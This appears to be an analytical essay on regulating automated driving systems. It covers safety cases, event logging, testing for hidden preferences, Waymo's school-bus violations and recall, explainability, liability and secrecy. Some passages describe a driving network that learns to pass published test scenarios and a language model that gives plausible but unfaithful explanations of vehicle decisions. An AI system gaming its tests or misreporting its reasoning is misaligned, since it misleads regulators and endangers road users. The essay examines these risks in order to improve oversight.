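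The new UN rules also rely more on in-service monitoring and on documents such as the safety case than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. An invented example might read:

- **Claim:** the vehicle overtakes cyclists safely.
- **Argument:** it always leaves them at least 1.5 metres, as a competent and careful driver would.
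- **Evidence:** 10,000 simulated overtaking manoeuvres and 200 on a test track.

A regulator can check whether the evidence supports the claim and look for what the claims leave out. This claim does not cover what the vehicle does when leaving 1.5 metres would bring it close to an oncoming car, which is where its weights would matter most. To find out, the regulator has to ask for a claim about that situation. Learned habits are harder to find this way because a company cannot describe a habit it has not noticed.

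### What the vehicle records

The EU regulation lists 17 kinds of event that an ADS must record. They include switching the system on and off, requests to a remote operator and the operator's input, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures and lane changes. For each event the system stores the date, the time to within a second, the position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason.

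The software version is useful because investigators with access to it can run it again in a simulation of the scene and compare it with an earlier version. But the list does not include the paths that the planner rejected, the scores it gave them or its forecasts of what other people would do. The system has to keep a record of a completed lane change only if an emergency, a collision or a similar event follows within 30 seconds. A vehicle could therefore repeatedly pass cyclists too closely without recording it, as long as no such event followed.

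American investigators can demand much more after an incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the vehicle's planned path and its predictions for other road users, with a short explanation of each decision. Failing to answer fully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

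Such material helps to distinguish three causes of a failure to yield that look the same to a bystander. The vehicle may have failed to detect a pedestrian, detected her but wrongly predicted that she would wait, or predicted her movement correctly and driven on anyway. Only the third cause points to a weight or a rule in the software.

### Changing one detail

Testers can look for a hidden preference by running the same scene several times and changing a single feature of the pedestrian. Suppose a vehicle approaches a crossing at 50 km/h, brakes gently at 2 m/s², and produces these invented results:

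| Pedestrian | Distance at which the vehicle starts to slow | Speed at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Adult of average height | 30 m | 31 km/h |
| Child | 22 m | 37 km/h |
| Adult as short as the child | 22 m | 37 km/h |

The third test, with the short adult, shows that height is a more likely cause of the difference than age, probably because the cameras detect small people late. Without that test, the software would appear to value children less. If detection and planning are separate programs, testers can confirm that late detection is the cause by bypassing the cameras and giving the planner everyone's exact position. If the difference disappears, the fault was in detection.

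Tests can even measure an undisclosed weight. In the example of the pedestrian at the kerb, the vehicle slowed once the chance of a collision exceeded the weight given to delay divided by the weight given to hitting her. A tester can find that ratio without reading the code by gradually increasing the danger until the vehicle slows. Suppose the vehicle slows for most pedestrians at a chance of 1 in 50,000, but for a wheelchair user only at 1 in 25,000. The planner either gives her injury half as much weight as other pedestrians' injuries or estimates her danger at half its true level. She is less safe in both cases, though the vehicle's behaviour alone cannot show which is true.

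A learned driving policy needs more testing because small changes in light or background can alter what it does. If it stops for 90 per cent of younger pedestrians and 85 per cent of older ones, testers need roughly 700 runs with each group to detect the difference reliably. Doing that many runs is easy in simulation and very tedious on a track, but simulated pedestrians have to look real enough that the network reacts to them as it would on a street.

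Companies can also prepare for tests they know about. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A developer who repeatedly trains a network on the scenarios that regulators publish could get a similar result without meaning to cheat. Regulators can reduce this problem by changing the scenarios and keeping some secret.

### Counting what the fleet does

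Fleet statistics include the effects of choices that nobody thought to test, but they don't identify the cause. A count of failures also means little without the number of opportunities to fail. If Waymo's vehicles illegally passed 24 of 2,000 stopped school buses, the failure rate would be 1.2 per cent, but if they encountered 200,000, it would be about 0.012 per cent. In its letter, NHTSA therefore asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

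### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo had programmed its vehicles to do this, and also not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include school buses.

These two aims did not conflict until Waymo released new software on 20 August 2025, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, when a vehicle had stopped for a school bus, the ADS sometimes determined that the vehicle was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

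An update to Waymo's prediction software brought two reasonable priorities into conflict, and the software put the wrong one first. Apparently nobody at Waymo had decided that a bus's progress mattered more than the children getting off it. A regulator who had read both priorities in an approval document would probably not have objected to either.

The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September. That day, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo vehicle stopping for a school bus and then driving around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. The footage led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and thought other such incidents were likely to have happened.

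Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, while analysing why their vehicles were passing more school buses. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it assured the school district in Austin, Texas, that it had updated the software. The district replied later in November that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance (Austin ISD, 2025). Some of the five may have involved vehicles not yet updated.

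The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) records that an NHTSA official asked the company on 24 November whether it would do so. Waymo refused because it believed its recent changes had made the vehicles safe enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

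Waymo's recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It put the cause on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check. As with Tesla's rolling stops, no part had failed. Waymo reported 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

On 12 January 2026 another Waymo vehicle passed a school bus in Austin, for a different reason. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and recommends changes but does not regulate. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out.

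The November correction might not have prevented this even if it had worked perfectly. The relevant choice was how far to trust one person's answer. Waymo could have required a second opinion or made the vehicle wait until its cameras no longer detected a stop arm, though this would have added some delay. By mid-January, Austin had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

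Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (2026), the safety engineer Philip Koopman nevertheless argues, from the data he could find, that Waymo's record around school buses is far worse than that of human drivers. Those five drivers do not refute him, because cameras on the buses record people who break the law, and there are many more human drivers than Waymo cars.

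On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the remedy (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Both statements can be true if the later incidents happened mainly during the winter. But police or a school district can issue a citation only if a person or camera notices the violation, and schools were closed for part of the time since March.

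Waymo responded differently to a problem with construction zones a few months later. Waymo (2026) reports that it restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, and began lifting the restriction on 25 June, nine days after it started updating the software. Austin had asked for a similar precaution, limited to a few hours on school days. Mistakes are more dangerous at freeway speeds, which may explain the difference, but in both cases the company decided for itself how much risk was acceptable while it looked for a solution.

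### Must a company be able to explain a decision?

Waymo could trace the September violations to a change in prediction and a conflict between two priorities. A company whose vehicles run on a single network from sensors to steering may find no separate steps like these to examine. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a decision in a form that people can check. *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (Balcombe, 2023) argues for it with an example in which an automated vehicle hits a girl called Molly while she is crossing the road alone. If nobody else saw the crash, her family depends on the vehicle's data to learn what happened.

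Governments disagree about where an explainability requirement belongs. Britain left explainability out of its draft safety principles. The Department for Transport believes other parts of the regulatory framework can deal with it better, although some respondents had named transparent decisions as a mark of good automated driving. Under China's ethics guidelines of July 2025, developers should record their algorithms and keep them accessible. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation* (2025) lists transparency among the guidelines' basic principles. But access to an algorithm does not necessarily explain it, because an inspector can examine a network's millions of learned numbers and still understand very little.

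The UN is debating whether end-to-end systems need their own rules. The best reason for special rules is that a company has to understand a fault to show that it has corrected it. An engineer can reverse the order of two priorities in written code and check the result. Retraining a network may stop it from passing school buses but also change how it treats cyclists, so the company has to test everything again. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group on AI has listed risks at five stages, from specification to monitoring in use, and notes that current rules may need review because of how such systems are tested and updated.

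Opponents of special rules can reply that a collision does the same harm whatever software caused it. The boundary between end-to-end systems and those with separate programs would also be hard to draw, because most systems with separate programs already use neural networks for detection and prediction, and many end-to-end systems have internal parts. A company might then choose its design to avoid the stricter rules. Explanations can also mislead. A language model added to describe the vehicle's decisions may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what the vehicle did. Waymo's record shows that a company can explain one fault convincingly while violations continue for other reasons.

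According to GlobalAutoRegs, the governments and industry groups that Japan consulted broadly agree that UN Regulation No. 185 can cover end-to-end systems, that finding the root cause of a failure is important, and that these systems should not be a special case. This position is sensible if regulators apply it strictly. Every company would have to show that it can find and correct the cause of a failure. A company that cannot point to a cause inside its software would need much more evidence from tests such as those with the child and the short adult. The working group on automated driving expects to finish its final amendments by January 2029, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

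### Who answers for a choice?

Knowing why a vehicle did something does not settle who is responsible. In Germany the keeper of a vehicle, usually the owner or the company that runs it, is liable for injuries the vehicle causes even if not at fault, so victims don't have to prove anything about the software. The keeper's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but then someone has to show that the product was defective.

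A new EU directive should make this easier for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows courts to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that a defect would be excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume one, which could be expensive for a company that cannot explain its own network.

In Britain, insurers also pay victims first and can then pursue whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act makes an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or developer, responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives while the automated driving system is in control. So if an owner selects a brisk driving mode and the vehicle speeds, the company that offered the mode seems to be responsible. When nobody on board is in charge,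 a licensed operator has general responsibility for problems on the journey. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold certain safety information or give false information, but the full system is not yet in operation.

California had a simpler problem. Its traffic tickets were designed for drivers, so when police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo vehicle after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice carries no fine of its own, but it goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend a company's permit.

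Austin, by contrast, issued $300 tickets, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). At that rate, all 24 violations would cost $7,200, about a quarter of the maximum penalty for one day's failure to answer NHTSA's questions. A company with thousands of vehicles can treat a fine that may make one driver more careful as a running cost. California's notices could be more effective if the department acts on the record they build up of each company's violations.

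### What companies keep secret

A company responding to NHTSA can ask the agency to keep business information confidential. It submits a full response for the agency and a redacted one for the public, with reasons for each request. Companies usually cite trade secrets, which is a good reason to withhold source code or a detailed cost function. They can also argue that people who knew a vehicle's exact thresholds could force it to stop, and that video would identify passengers and passers-by. The EU regulation similarly protects privacy by removing dates and identifying details from some of the data that investigators retrieve after a crash.

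These reasons are weaker for simple counts. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA marked the total number of school bus incidents in its November filing as confidential. The public therefore knows that most of the incidents came after the remedy, but not whether it was 16 out of 30 or 160 out of 300. The total would not help a competitor build a better planner. If Waymo also had to publish how many stopped buses its vehicles encountered, competitors might learn something about where and when it drives, but parents could work out how often its vehicles fail to stop.
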